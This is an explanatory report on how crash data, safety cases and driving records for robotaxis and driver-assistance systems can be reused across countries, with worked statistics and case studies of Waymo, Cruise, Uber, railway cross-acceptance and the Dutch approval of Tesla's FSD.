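Aviation has the best-known arrangements for learning from accidents. Under international rules, the country where an accident happens normally investigates it, and the countries where the aircraft was designed and built can take part. The investigation's sole aim is to prevent further accidents, not to assign blame. Airliners carry recorders that survive most crashes, and investigators usually publish what they find.

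Aviation also collects reports of mistakes that did no harm. American pilots can submit them in confidence to a programme run by NASA, which removes the names before sharing the reports. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the FAA, but this protection does not cover crimes or accidents.

Britain has long had specialist investigators for air, sea and rail accidents. The IET says they have contributed "massively" to safety, and in 2021 it urged the government to create an equivalent for roads. The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for inspectors to investigate incidents involving automated vehicles, and states that their purpose is not to establish blame or liability. Until the full regime takes effect, Britain will depend mainly on reports from companies in the pilot scheme.

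In the United States, the National Transportation Safety Board, which is independent of the regulators, investigates a small number of road crashes in depth. Since 2021, NHTSA has required companies to report crashes involving automated driving, which gives it many more cases but much less detail about each.

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact but never correctly predicted her path, partly because its designers had not allowed for pedestrians crossing away from a marked crossing. The person at the wheel had been looking at a phone. The Board also criticised Uber's safety culture and recommended that the company finish introducing a safety management system, a method the car industry borrowed from aviation. Designing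 for pedestrians who cross away from marked crossings matters even more in London, where people may legally cross almost anywhere.

Regulators cannot learn a safety lesson from an accident report that leaves out what went wrong. In San Francisco in October 2023, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a robotaxi run by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The robotaxi struck her and stopped, then tried to pull over and dragged her about 20 feet. Any car that pulls over automatically after a collision could do the same, in any city. The UN's draft rule that a vehicle must stay where it is after a collision deals with this danger, but nobody could have learned of the danger from Cruise's first reports to NHTSA, which left out the dragging. The company later paid a $1.5 million penalty.

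A lesson from an incident transfers only if someone establishes the cause honestly and the same cause is possible in the other system. The London Assembly Transport Committee took evidence from Jeff Tumlin, who ran San Francisco's transport agency when robotaxis arrived there. Its report warns of hesitant vehicles, unexpected manoeuvres and poor interaction with emergency services. These warnings transfer more easily than the American crash rates the committee doubts, because they require only that something similar could happen in London.

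### What must match before countries pool their data

The UN rules will require companies to monitor vehicles in service, but regulators can't add one country's reports to another's unless at least five definitions match.

- **What counts as a crash.** NHTSA's reporting order, as amended in 2025, covers automated-driving crashes likely to cause more than $1,000 of property damage. The UN draft's thresholds include an injury that needs medical attention and damage that requires a tow.
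- **How bad it was.** Britain and the United States both count a death within 30 days as a road death. "Serious injury" is less consistent, because it may depend on a police officer's judgement or a medical diagnosis.
- **Who was driving.** NHTSA's order includes crashes in which the system was in use at any time in the previous 30 seconds. Counting only systems in use at the moment of impact would leave out a car that hands over to its driver just before it hits something.
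- **How much driving there was.** Miles with a safety driver should be separate from miles without one, and trips with passengers from empty ones.
- **Which system, and where.** Each record needs the software version and enough detail about road and weather to show whether the car was inside its ODD.

Suppose a fleet has 40 crashes in a year. In 25, the damage exceeds $1,000 but nobody is hurt and the vehicles can drive away. Ten require a tow, and another five cause an injury that needs medical attention. An authority using the American threshold would record all 40, while one using only the two UN thresholds would record 15. If two identical fleets reported under these different rules, one would appear almost three times as dangerous as the other.

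Regulators could recode their records to fit the narrower definition if companies had recorded enough detail. But they can't recover the minor crashes that the UN thresholds leave out. It would therefore be sensible for countries to agree on a common record of each crash, even if they keep different reporting thresholds.

### Railway safety cases in three parts

Railways have tried for decades to make approval evidence usable in more than one country. The railway term is cross-acceptance. The draft of CENELEC's *EN 50129* (2026), the European safety standard for signalling electronics, defines it as the status of a product that one authority has accepted and others can accept without further assessment. An older guide, CENELEC's *CLC/TR 50506-1* (2007), divides the subject matter into three. (CENELEC withdrew the guide in 2018, but the new draft keeps the distinction.)

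1. A **generic product** performs certain functions under stated conditions. An example is the computer inside an interlocking, the equipment that stops signallers from setting conflicting routes for trains.
2. A **generic application** adapts such products to a class of uses. It might be an interlocking set up for one country's signalling practice.
3. A **specific application** is one installation, such as the interlocking at a particular station with its own track layout.

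A generic product, a generic application and a single installation can each have their own safety case. Cross-acceptance applies to the generic product and application, but never to a single installation. The Irish rail regulator, CRR, allows a project's safety case to refer to the generic ones so that nobody repeats the same assessment. The Warwick framework similarly has separate safety cases for the machine and the place, but the railway scheme adds a middle layer for national practice, where much of the trouble has occurred.

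Rail Engineer's *Cross Acceptance of Systems and Equipment* reports that engineers at Manchester South brought in a signalling system designed to turn signals black if something failed, whereas British practice requires them to turn red. Whether a failed signal is safe depends on what drivers expect to see, so evidence that the equipment failed as designed was not enough to show that it was safe in Britain. The signals' brightness did not meet the British specification either. Clashes with British operating rules also caused problems for a project at Horsham, which its sponsors eventually abandoned.

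Some transfers have succeeded. The train-control system that Bombardier developed for Pittsburgh later moved to the Madrid Metro. Engineers used elements of cross-acceptance and ran the new system in the background for a time before relying on it. The transfer of the same system to part of the London Underground failed, mainly because of doubts about the system's maturity and because it could not meet the Underground's older specifications. The engineering company Atkins adopted an American interlocking for use in Britain. Approval required some modifications and "was not cheap", but Rail Engineer says the principles of cross-acceptance made it easier.

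Signalling engineers first proposed cross-acceptance in 1992, but Rail Engineer reports that it has "not really" become the norm in Europe. The article mentions 27 sets of operating rules, and an approval industry that would lose work if authorities accepted one another's findings. These examples come from one article and don't show how often cross-acceptance succeeds. But signalling equipment is used on fixed tracks with trained drivers, and approving it abroad has still taken more work than people expected, so approving robotaxis abroad will probably not be easier.

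### Finding which evidence a change has undermined

The railway method works best when engineers can separate the generic software from the local settings. A learned model mixes the two, because the same weights may hold what it learned about pedestrians in general and about pedestrians in Phoenix. *Transfer Assurance for Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems* (Picardi, Hawkins and colleagues, 2023) proposes a way to keep part of a safety case when a model changes. The method was designed for models that engineers retrain after deployment, but it can also apply to models moved to another country.

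Engineers first review the evidence, assumptions and context in the original safety case to identify conditions that would invalidate its argument if they changed. They then build monitors for those changes. When a monitor gives a warning, people who understand the safety case assess how the change affects it. They might restrict where the system operates, or retrain part of the model and repeat only the affected stages of the assurance work. Evidence about old data and unchanged parts of the model can stay in the safety case.

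One of their examples has numbers. An object classifier is right 87% of the time, and the safety case assumes that the vehicle meets the object once every ten hours. Multiplying the error rate by the encounter rate gives

0.13 × 0.1 = 0.013 errors an hour

or about one error every 77 hours. If the vehicle moves to a city where it meets the object once an hour, the classifier will make an error about every 8 hours, even though its accuracy hasn't changed. A reviewer who saw only the accuracy figure would miss the tenfold increase.

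Picardi and colleagues say they do not yet have a strategy for partly assuring a model that learns in increments, or guidance on when to gather more data and when to restrict the system's use. Freezing some of the model's layers ensures that those layers process the same image in the same way, but it does not ensure that they extract the information the car needs from images of a London street. For now, the method is more reliable for identifying which evidence to doubt than for proving that the rest of the evidence is still valid.

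### A Phoenix robotaxi moves to London

Suppose a company runs driverless robotaxis in Phoenix, on city streets at up to 45 mph, and wants to offer the same service in London. It keeps the cars' hardware and the learned model that detects objects, but retrains the separate model that plans the car's path so that it can drive on the left. Each claim in the Phoenix safety case then needs to be re-examined.

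| Claim in the Phoenix safety case | In London | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| A backup computer stops the car if the main one fails | Stands | The hardware and backup software are the same |
| The recorder keeps sensor data from before and after a crash | Stands | The recorder is the same |
| The detector recognises a pedestrian in clear view on a dry test track | Stands | The detector and the test conditions are the same |
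| The company investigates faults and corrects them across the fleet | Stands for head office, needs new evidence locally | The London depot has new staff and contractors |
| The car detects people and cyclists in traffic | Needs new evidence | Buses and crowds will hide them more often |
| It predicts what pedestrians will do | Needs new evidence | People in London cross away from crossings more freely |
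| It notices when rain is too heavy for it | Needs new evidence | London has roughly three times as much rain |
| It can find a safe place to stop | Needs new evidence | A stopped car may block a narrow street |
| It gives way to emergency vehicles | Needs new evidence | Their markings, lights and sirens differ |
| Remote staff answer in time | Needs new evidence | The network, workload and streets are new |
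| It obeys traffic law | Fails | The law and the side of the road are different |
| It meets the vehicle rules because the maker has certified it | Fails | Britain requires vehicle approval |
| It crashes less often than local drivers | Fails | The local drivers in that comparison were in Phoenix |

The robotaxi may well be safer than London's drivers, but the Phoenix safety case doesn't establish that. The crash record is still some evidence of the system's general competence. According to *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (2026), current practice often either reuses such evidence in full or discards it, and how much weight it deserves is partly a statistical question.

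A London service would also raise questions that the Phoenix safety case may not cover. The London Assembly committee heard no convincing plans for protecting a passenger who suffers an assault or a medical emergency, and noted that the vehicles now on trial are not wheelchair accessible. The company would have to add claims on such matters as well as check the existing ones.

The table assumes that the company does not retrain the detector. If the company retrains it on London images, somebody has to repeat at least part of the track testing. Yet retraining may be the best way to make the car safe. *Toward Fully Autonomous Driving* (2026) cites a study in which models tuned to each setting predicted road users' movements better than one model trained across diverse settings. As a company adapts its car more closely to London, it can rely less on evidence from Phoenix. Ullrich and colleagues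 suggest separate modules for particular skills, such as a pedestrian predictor trained for each country, which would at least limit how much has to change.

The University of York's guidance on safety cases for whole autonomous systems starts by defining what the system can do, where it will operate and what scenarios it will meet there. For London, engineers would have to redo much of that first stage before they could know which later evidence to keep. They could then begin with a smaller area, exclude heavy rain, and compare the system's decisions with those of a supervising human driver. Madrid did something similar with its trains.

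Companies in London are already at about this point. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis in Phoenix, began testing 24 vehicles in London this year, each with a driver at the wheel and no passengers, according to the London Assembly. Uber and Wayve have approval for up to 15 supervised vehicles for a year. Popa reports that by 4 September nobody had completed the first stage of the permit process for running vehicles without a driver in London.

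### Secrecy, liability and blame

Companies have good commercial reasons to keep safety information to themselves. Rail Engineer says signalling suppliers are reluctant to reveal full details of their software, which another country's assessor may need. NHTSA lets companies ask it to withhold three parts of a crash report: the software version, whether the vehicle was within its operational design domain, and the narrative of what happened. A foreign authority would need those parts to decide whether the same kind of crash could happen on its own roads.

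Authorities could exchange the full files in confidence and publish only the hazard and its cause. Other companies need to know that a certain kind of sensor can fail in heavy smoke, but they don't need the code that fixed the problem. WMG points to aviation's strong culture of sharing safety data and argues that companies should not use safety to sell their own brands. That will be hard for robotaxi companies, which are asking the public to accept a new product largely because it is safe.

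Liability can also discourage companies from sharing or seeking safety information. A company that explains how its software contributed to a crash may give the injured person's lawyer evidence to use against it. If it learns of a hazard from abroad and does nothing, a court may hold that against it as well, so its lawyers may prefer that it not receive such information. In aviation, American law partly addresses this problem by barring the National Transportation Safety Board's conclusions about an accident from lawsuits for damages. Crash reports to NHTSA have no comparable protection. Extending it to them would encourage candour, but victims should still be able to get the underlying facts from the company, because otherwise the change would improve safety data but weaken the public's rights.

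Fear of blame is harder to deal with on roads than in aviation. Once NASA removes a pilot's name from a report, thousands of pilots could have written it. A report about a driverless taxi in London might point to one of two companies, no matter what the authority deleted. Companies also fear losing their permits, as happened to Cruise in California. It probably makes more sense to protect the engineer or remote operator who reports a problem than to protect the company. Cruise's omissions are a reason to keep penalties for companies that hide what happened, because nobody can learn from an incident that a company has misdescribed.

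### Things that only look alike

Sharing can create a danger if people mistake a familiar system for a safe one. The European Space Agency's first Ariane 5 rocket reused navigation software that had worked well on Ariane 4. Ariane 5 gained horizontal speed much faster after launch, so one number became too large for the space the software allowed. The main and backup units ran the same software and failed in the same way. The rocket broke up about 40 seconds into its flight in June 1996.

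The engineers' reasons for leaving that number unprotected depended on Ariane 4's path, and nobody had tested the unit with a realistic simulation of Ariane 5's. Years of successful flights had made the software look better proven than it was, because none had exposed it to the new path.

CENELEC's withdrawn guide generally assumes that the new setting has "significant synergies" with the old one, but an assessor should check whether it does. Phoenix and London both have traffic lights, speed limits in miles per hour and drivers who speak English, but these similarities don't help much in predicting whether a car will detect a cyclist behind a bus. A receiving authority should ask the developer which facts about the original setting each claim depends on, then check those facts locally. If the developer can't name them, the authority won't know whether the evidence still applies.

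## How much evidence from one country counts in another

An authority that has worked out which parts of a foreign safety case still apply must also decide how much weight to give the driving record behind it. Counting every mile in Phoenix as a mile in London overstates the evidence, but ignoring the Phoenix miles wastes evidence that would take a long time to replace. The weight the authority chooses between these extremes can add or remove several years of required local driving.

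### How many miles show that deaths are rare

Suppose a car has the same small chance, r, of a fatal crash in every mile it drives. The chance that it drives n miles without one is (1 − r)ⁿ, which is almost exactly e^(−rn) when r is small. To claim with 95% confidence that the rate is below r, the developer needs a record so long that a car with a rate of r would complete it without a death only 5% of the time:

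e^(−rn) = 0.05, so n = −ln(0.05) / r ≈ 3 / r

If a car's true death rate is r per mile or higher, the chance that it drives 3/r miles without a death is at most about 5%. The probability that the rate is below r also depends on what the authority had reason to believe before the driving began, so it need not be 95%.

The best-known use of this formula is in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock for the American research organisation RAND. The report applied the formula to the 2013 American rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, which gave a result of 275 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars averaging 25 mph would have to drive day and night for twelve and a half years to cover that distance. With Britain's lower death rate as the target, the formula gives about 625 million miles.

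The figure of 275 million miles is a minimum because it assumes that nobody dies. One death raises the requirement to about 435 million. Proving that a car is safer than human drivers takes far more driving. Kalra and Paddock calculated that if the car's true death rate were 20% below theirs, a test would need 11 billion miles to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. They concluded that test driving alone can't establish safety before cars go on sale.

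### The driverless record so far

By the end of June 2026 Waymo had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver, almost exactly RAND's distance. But in January 2025 a speeding car in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo, and killed a man in one of the others. The Waymo was not at fault, but the crash still counts in the comparison because the human death rate includes crashes like it. Waymo says it still has too few miles to compare fatal crashes statistically, so it reports them together with serious injuries.

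The results for more common crashes are strong. Waymo's cars had about 3 crashes that killed or seriously injured someone, while human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. They had about 180 crashes that injured anyone, while human drivers would have had over 1,000.

Waymo takes data on its own crashes from the reports it must file with NHTSA, and data on human drivers' crashes from police records in the same areas. It leaves out freeways, gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most, and counts crashes regardless of fault. It also raises the human figure for injury crashes to account for the roughly 32% that people don't report to the police.

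Some differences remain. These cities have hardly any snow, the human mileage data don't show the time of day, and the human drivers include drunk ones and people in old cars. Waymo also pools the data from all its software releases, because splitting them would leave too few crashes to analyse. It decides whether its cars are safe enough through a safety case before release, and doesn't offer the comparison as proof of that.

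The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, an American research body funded by insurers, independently checked Waymo's safety record. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports 68% fewer crashes of the kind people normally report to the police, over about 50 million driverless miles up to 2024. The reduction for injury crashes was 81%, close to Waymo's own figure of 82%. The researchers could not calculate a rate for any other company because only Waymo publishes its driverless mileage.

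IIHS, however, found a reduction of only 35% in San Francisco, while Waymo reports 90%. Both figures may be right, because IIHS counted all reportable crashes over an earlier period and Waymo counted injury crashes. A foreign authority would still need to know which figure it was relying on.

Waymo's results by city also suggest what kind of figure is better to borrow.

| City | Waymo's injury crashes per million miles | Human drivers' injury crashes per million miles | Reduction |
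|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 0.56 | 1.95 | 71% |
| San Francisco | 0.67 | 6.71 | 90% |
| Los Angeles | 0.86 | 2.49 | 65% |
| Austin | 0.52 | 3.25 | 84% |
| Atlanta | 0.81 | 6.44 | 87% |

If officials in San Francisco had only the Los Angeles record, applying its 65% reduction to San Francisco's human drivers would predict 2.3 injury crashes per million miles for Waymo. Using Waymo's Los Angeles rate directly would predict 0.86, much closer to the actual 0.67. Waymo's rate varies less between cities than the human rate does, so an authority may do better to use an autonomous system's crash rate from elsewhere and compare it with local drivers than to apply the percentage reduction. But this pattern comes from five American cities, and part of the variation among human drivers may come from how fully each city records injuries.

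### Giving foreign miles a weight

Designers of clinical trials have a similar problem when they want to reuse results from earlier patients. One solution is the power prior, which the statisticians Joseph Ibrahim and Ming-Hui Chen proposed in 2000. It raises the likelihood of the old data, meaning their probability under an assumed rate, to a power w between 0 and 1. For a foreign record of m miles without a death, the likelihood at a death rate of r per mile is e^(−rm). Raising this to the power w gives e^(−rwm), the likelihood of w × m miles without a death, so each foreign mile counts as a fraction w of a local one.

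If the authority requires 275 million miles and the company has 200 million clean foreign miles, the company must drive 275 − 200w million miles locally.

| Weight w | Foreign miles counted | Local miles still to drive | Time for 100 cars driving nonstop at 25 mph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 200 million | 75 million | about 3½ years |
| 0.5 | 100 million | 175 million | 8 years |
| 0.1 | 20 million | 255 million | over 11 years |
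| 0 | none | 275 million | 12½ years |

If evidence from abroad counted at half weight, 175 million miles would still have to be driven. Waymo's 24 test cars in London would take 33 years to cover that distance, driving nonstop at about 25 miles per hour.

The driving records can't show which row is right. If the car's death rate were 0.2 per 100 million miles abroad and ten times that in London, it would still have an 82% chance of completing its first 10 million London miles without a death, compared with 98% if London were no more dangerous. A deathless first 10 million miles is therefore weak evidence about w. Ruling out the higher rate would take about 150 million local miles, and an authority with that much local evidence would have little need for the foreign record.

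But w depends on a ratio that engineers can investigate. If the car's fatal crash rate is k times as high in the new country as in the old one, then m foreign miles without a fatal crash count as m / k local miles, so w = 1 / k. Choosing a weight of 0.5 means claiming that the car's fatal crash rate will be at most twice as high in the new country.

### Finding a range that officials can defend

Comparing the two operational design domains (ODDs) is a way to estimate k. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (Op den Camp and de Gelder, 2025) describes how to estimate risk from scenarios, such as a cyclist emerging from behind a bus. For each scenario, engineers multiply how often it occurs, how likely the car is to crash in it, and how bad the crash would be, then add up the results. The frequencies come from recordings of ordinary traffic, and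 the crash likelihood and severity come from simulation. European projects are linking scenario databases so that users can search them together, which would make it easier to compare countries.

Here is an example with invented numbers. In its home city, half of the car's fatal risk comes from junctions, 30% from pedestrians and 20% from cyclists. The new city has similar junctions, but per mile the car meets twice as many pedestrians and five times as many cyclists. If it handles each encounter as well as before,

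k = (0.5 × 1) + (0.3 × 2) + (0.2 × 5) = 2.1

and w is 0.48. If local cyclists also behave less predictably, doubling the chance of a fatal crash in each encounter, k rises to 3.1 and w falls to 0.32. The authority might then use a range of 0.3 to 0.5, which leaves between 175 and 215 million local miles.

Miles driven on older software versions should be discounted further. Suppose only 50 million of the 200 million foreign miles come from the version the company wants to bring. If those miles have a weight of 0.4 and the older ones a weight of 0.2, the foreign record is worth 50 million local miles instead of 80 million.

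The authority should fix the range before it sees the local results, because someone who wants a particular answer can easily find assumptions that produce it. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2021), who wrote safety-case templates for a British defence laboratory, recommend listing a claim's "defeaters" (reasons it might be wrong) and answering each one. For a claim that k is at most 3, one defeater would be a local scenario missing from the database.

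A low weight also discounts deaths abroad. If w is 0.1, each counts as only a tenth of a death, though the fault that caused it may be just as dangerous at home. Officials should investigate foreign deaths individually, whatever weight they give to miles driven abroad.

### Combining driving with earlier evidence

RAND's calculation ignores what developers know about a car's design before it goes on the road. Bev Littlewood, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others developed conservative Bayesian inference to combine such knowledge with driving records.

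Ordinary Bayesian inference starts from a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate, and updates it as miles accumulate. Few assessors could justify a prior in such detail, and when there are almost no failures to learn from, the details they made up can determine the result. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a much simpler statement, such as 90% confidence that the car meets its design target. It then takes the lowest confidence that any prior consistent with that statement would produce.

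Zhao, Robu and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing*, applied this to RAND's problem. Let p be the human death rate, ε a design target a hundred times lower, and θ the confidence, before any road testing, that the car meets the target. If nobody has died, the worst case is a car that either just meets the target or is only slightly worse than human drivers, because slightly worse cars are the hardest to expose by driving. Bayes' theorem then gives the distance needed for 95% confidence that the car is at least as safe as human drivers:

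n = [ln 19 − ln(θ / (1 − θ))] / (p − ε)

The 19 comes from the 95% confidence level, which means odds of 19 to 1. With θ = 0.9 the car needs to drive 69 million miles without a death, and with θ = 0.1 it needs to drive 476 million. At θ = 0.5 the formula gives 273 million, almost the same as RAND's figure.

At θ = 0.95 it gives zero. The method's weakness is that it makes conservative assumptions about everything except θ, so an overconfident assessor can set θ high enough to remove the need for a road test. Zhao and colleagues suggest basing θ on simulation, or on verification of simple backup systems that don't use machine learning. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, a member of the team defends this approach as more realistic than RAND's reasoning, but also values calculations from mileage alone because they expose claims based on far too little evidence.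 A thorough foreign assessment could reasonably raise θ as well, but the authority would then have to avoid counting the same foreign miles both in θ and through w.

*Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* extends the method to a change of surroundings. In its example, a car that has driven in a city in winter now drives there in summer. The assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous, because adverse scenarios make up 9% of driving in summer and 14% in winter. The assessor wants to show that the car fails in at most one scenario in 1,000. After 200 summer scenarios without a failure, the assessor is 84% confident of this if the winter record is ignored, and 90% confident if 1,000 winter scenarios without a failure are included. Those 1,000 winter scenarios add as much confidence as about 120 more summer ones would, so each counts for about 0.12 of a summer scenario.

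Further winter driving adds less and less confidence, because confidence approaches a limit set partly by the remaining doubt about whether summer is safer. Giving foreign miles a fixed weight ignores this limit, and would let a company with enough of them skip local driving altogether. The example is also favourable, because few assessors would be 90% confident that London is no more dangerous than Phoenix for a car trained in Phoenix.

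*Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025) cites work by Littlewood and David Wright showing that, when a failure is followed by a repair, it is more conservative to keep the failure and the earlier successes on the record, and assume the repair changed nothing, than to restart the count from zero. Suppose a car has a fatal crash after 50 million miles. On RAND's approach, restarting the count would require 275 million more miles, while keeping the death on the record would require about 385 million more.

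An authority can't wait for hundreds of millions of local miles before it permits a service, because the service has to operate to accumulate them. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) describes a staged alternative called confidence bootstrapping. The authority assesses how likely the fleet is to get through a limited period without a failure, and permits only as much driving as that assessment justifies. If the period passes safely, the evidence supports a longer one. Foreign miles are most useful at the start of this process, when there are no local ones.

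### Counting injuries and near misses

Officials can learn sooner from more frequent events. Under RAND's assumptions, a car needs only 3.9 million miles without an injury to show that it matches the human rate of reported injuries. Real fleets do injure people, so a practical trial would set a maximum number of injury crashes instead.

A limit of two injury crashes in 2 million miles would be a feasible test for Waymo's cars in London. Suppose that, for lack of a local benchmark, the test uses Waymo's American averages of 3.77 injury crashes per million miles for human drivers and 0.67 for its own cars. Human drivers would average about 7.5 injury crashes over 2 million miles and would have two or fewer only 2% of the time. Cars that matched Waymo's American record would have two or fewer about 85% of the time. Waymo's 24 London cars could cover the distance in under five months of nonstop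 driving at 25 mph.

It is hard to predict deaths from injuries. In Waymo's comparison, human drivers have about 18 injury crashes for every one that kills or seriously injures someone, while Waymo has about 60. Applying the human ratio to Waymo's injury crashes would have predicted about 10 severe crashes instead of 3, making its cars look more dangerous than they were, though 3 crashes are too few to measure the ratio well. Another system might have few minor crashes but a rare fault that kills, in which case its injury record would make it look safer than it is.

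Some frequent events are worse guides to safety. Developers have long published how often a safety driver takes over from the system, but Zhao and colleagues warn that using this rate to measure safety is wrong and potentially dangerous. Doing so rewards companies for having fewer takeovers, which they can achieve with drivers who trust the car too much.

Regulators and companies use measurements called safety performance indicators to monitor safety in service. These can include near misses and risky behaviour as well as crashes. In the European Commission's test on recordings of American drivers, distance to the vehicle ahead scored 0.883, according to GlobalAutoRegs. This means that a randomly chosen crash would score as riskier than a randomly chosen stretch of normal driving 88% of the time. For time to collision, the figure was 83%.

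Those are good scores, but crashes are so rare that even a good indicator produces mostly false alarms. An indicator with a score of 0.88 might catch 80% of crashes while flagging 20% of normal driving. If one stretch of driving in 100,000 ends in a crash, there would be about 25,000 false alarms for each crash caught. An authority could use such an indicator to compare fleets or notice that one is getting worse, but not to predict which car is about to crash.

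Following distance may also fail to predict crashes for driverless cars. People follow too closely when they are impatient or distracted, which also makes them crash. A driving system normally keeps the distance its engineers chose, even when it is about to miss a hazard. Following distance would not have revealed that Uber's test car could not predict Elaine Herzberg's path across the road. Front-to-rear collisions account for about half of Waymo's injury crashes, compared with a sixth of those in the human benchmark. When another driver hits a robotaxi from behind, the robotaxi's distance from the car in front may be irrelevant. A developer could also improve its score by lengthening the gap, without correcting whatever makes its cars crash.

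Researchers need data on near misses and crashes from the same automated fleet to find indicators that predict injuries. Waymo's American fleet is probably large enough to supply both, but its public safety data cover only crashes. If a near-miss indicator did predict injuries in the American fleet, authorities in London could try it on a much smaller fleet, after checking that the ratio of injuries to near misses is similar on London's streets.

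## When one regulator can rely on another's safety process

An authority that gives miles driven abroad a weight of 0.4 is already trusting someone to have counted the crashes and found their causes. Usually the manufacturer counted them and another regulator checked its work. The authority therefore needs some reason to believe that the other regulator checked properly before it decides how far to discount the miles.

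### Five conditions and how to check them

A regulator is justified in relying on another's safety process if it has good reason to think that the other regulator is competent to assess this kind of product, is independent of the maker, uses known criteria, shows its evidence, and corrects its errors. A good reputation isn't enough, because it is based on past products and the next one may be different.

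| Condition | How a receiving authority can check it | A sign that it doesn't hold |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Peer review by foreign regulators, joint audits, repeating a few of the tests | Its staff can't explain the maker's safety argument without the maker's help |
| Independence | Who pays and appoints the assessors, and whether the authority has ever refused a powerful applicant | The maker's employees make most of the findings |
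| Known criteria | Published methods, and a trial in which both authorities judge the same old files | The two authorities reject different files |
| Evidence | The full file, in confidence, with the right to choose which parts to examine | The authority sends only a certificate or a summary |
| Correction | A record of withdrawn approvals, a duty to notify others, and a safeguard clause | Other authorities learn of faults from the newspapers |

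Regulators already use most of these checks somewhere. The International Atomic Energy Agency sends teams of foreign regulators to review a country's nuclear regulator. American officials rate foreign aviation authorities against international standards. They downgraded Mexico in 2021, and its airlines could not add flights to the United States until the rating recovered in 2023. UN Regulation 155, on vehicle cybersecurity, requires authorities to tell one another, before granting their first approval, which methods and criteria they will use.

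A peer review examines an organisation's staff and procedures, so it can easily miss a mistake about a particular product. Joint audits and shared files reveal more about the product, but they take up skilled staff time, which reliance is supposed to save. A safeguard clause lets the receiving authority stop sales when it finds a danger. This limits the harm if the authority was wrong to trust the other regulator, but it doesn't verify that regulator's work.

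### How Tesla's software reached European roads

Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised), or FSD, steers, brakes and accelerates, but a driver must watch the road throughout, so it is driver assistance and not an autonomous system. It is still a good test case for reliance between regulators, because one European authority approved it and 26 other countries had to decide how to respond.

The Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved Tesla's driver-assistance system on 10 April 2026. UN Regulation 171 covers this kind of system, but Tesla's doesn't fully comply with it, according to Jakobi's *Tesla Assisted Driving*. RDW therefore used Article 39 of the EU's type-approval law, an exemption for new technology.

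1. The maker explains why its technology conflicts with existing rules and presents test results showing that it is at least as safe as the rules require.
2. The authority can grant a provisional approval, valid only in its own country. It sends a file with this information to the European Commission and the other member states.
3. Any other member state may accept the provisional approval for its own roads.
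4. The member states vote on a Commission draft in the Technical Committee – Motor Vehicles. Approval needs at least 15 of the 27 countries, representing 65% of the EU's population.
5. If the draft passes, the approval can become valid throughout the EU. If it fails, the national approvals lapse after six months.

*Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) describes the legal route differently, as an approval under Regulation 171 that other countries accepted under mutual recognition. RDW may well have applied that regulation to the parts of the system that comply with it. But mutual recognition would have obliged the other countries to accept the approval, whereas Article 39 gave them a choice, so those that accepted it chose to rely on RDW.

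When RDW explained its decision, it pointed out that Ford already had an Article 39 approval for hands-off driving on motorways, and that BMW had an approval for hands-off driving with automated lane changes. Tesla's system takes over more of the driving and also works in cities and on rural roads.

### The Dutch authority's case

RDW's *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised* describes more than 18 months of assessment. RDW carried out over 1,000 test runs itself, and testing took more than 3,000 hours on tracks and public roads, in busy cities and extreme weather. RDW also used data from 1.8 million kilometres driven in Europe with the system. It compared those test cars with recent Teslas that lacked the system, and its own data experts reviewed Tesla's statistics. RDW now requires monthly safety reports, although the law requires only annual ones.

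By June, nearly 40,000 Dutch Teslas had driven about 24 million kilometres with the system without what RDW calls "relevant incidents". In late November, RDW still reported that no relevant incident had required it to intervene, according to TecStudio's *RDW não precisou intervir em incidentes relevantes com direção assistida da Tesla* (2026). This is reassuring about common faults but is weak evidence about deaths, because Dutch traffic kills roughly four or five people per billion vehicle-kilometres, so ordinary drivers would on average cause only about 0.1 deaths over 24 million kilometres. RDW's explanation also doesn't define a relevant incident.

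RDW has also changed its claim about the system's safety. In April it said strict monitoring of the driver made the system safer than other driver assistance. In June it said the system was "at least as safe". The second claim is enough for an exemption, which requires only equivalent safety. But a country that accepted the approval because of the first claim might want to know why the wording changed.

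### Who accepted the approval and who hesitated

Lithuania and Estonia were the first to follow the Netherlands, in May. Denmark, Belgium and Slovenia had joined them by September, and Popa reports that none of the five ran its own tests. An authority can rely on RDW without repeating every test, but it would be at fault if it hadn't checked RDW's work in some other way.

Estonia's and Denmark's reasons were mostly about responsibility. Just Auto reports that an Estonian official was worried about speeding but said the country had approved the system because the driver remains responsible. Denmark's road authority also said that drivers are fully responsible for their speed. This reasoning is sound for deciding whom the police should fine, but it is weaker as an argument about safety because the system may make the driver less attentive.

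Nordic officials were more sceptical. ARY News' *Tesla faces EU skepticism over automated-driving tech, records show* describes correspondence in which Swedish and Finnish officials raised concerns about speeding and icy roads. The concern about ice is whether evidence from one country applies in another. RDW tested in extreme weather, but Dutch winters have few of the conditions that Finnish drivers face for months. Finland could have resolved this by asking RDW for its results on ice or running a few tests itself. *Finland approves Tesla driver assistance system* (Vimal, 2026) reports that Finland's transport agency recognised the Dutch approval in November, after Tesla had made several changes, most notably removing references to autonomous driving.

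Italy accepted the approval later the same month. By 2 December twelve member states allowed the system, apparently counting the Netherlands.

### The dispute over speeding

Speed Offset, a function in European Teslas, let the driver set the system to exceed the speed limit by up to 50%. In a 50 km/h zone, the car could drive at 75 km/h. Braking distance grows with the square of speed, so it would have been 2.25 times as long.

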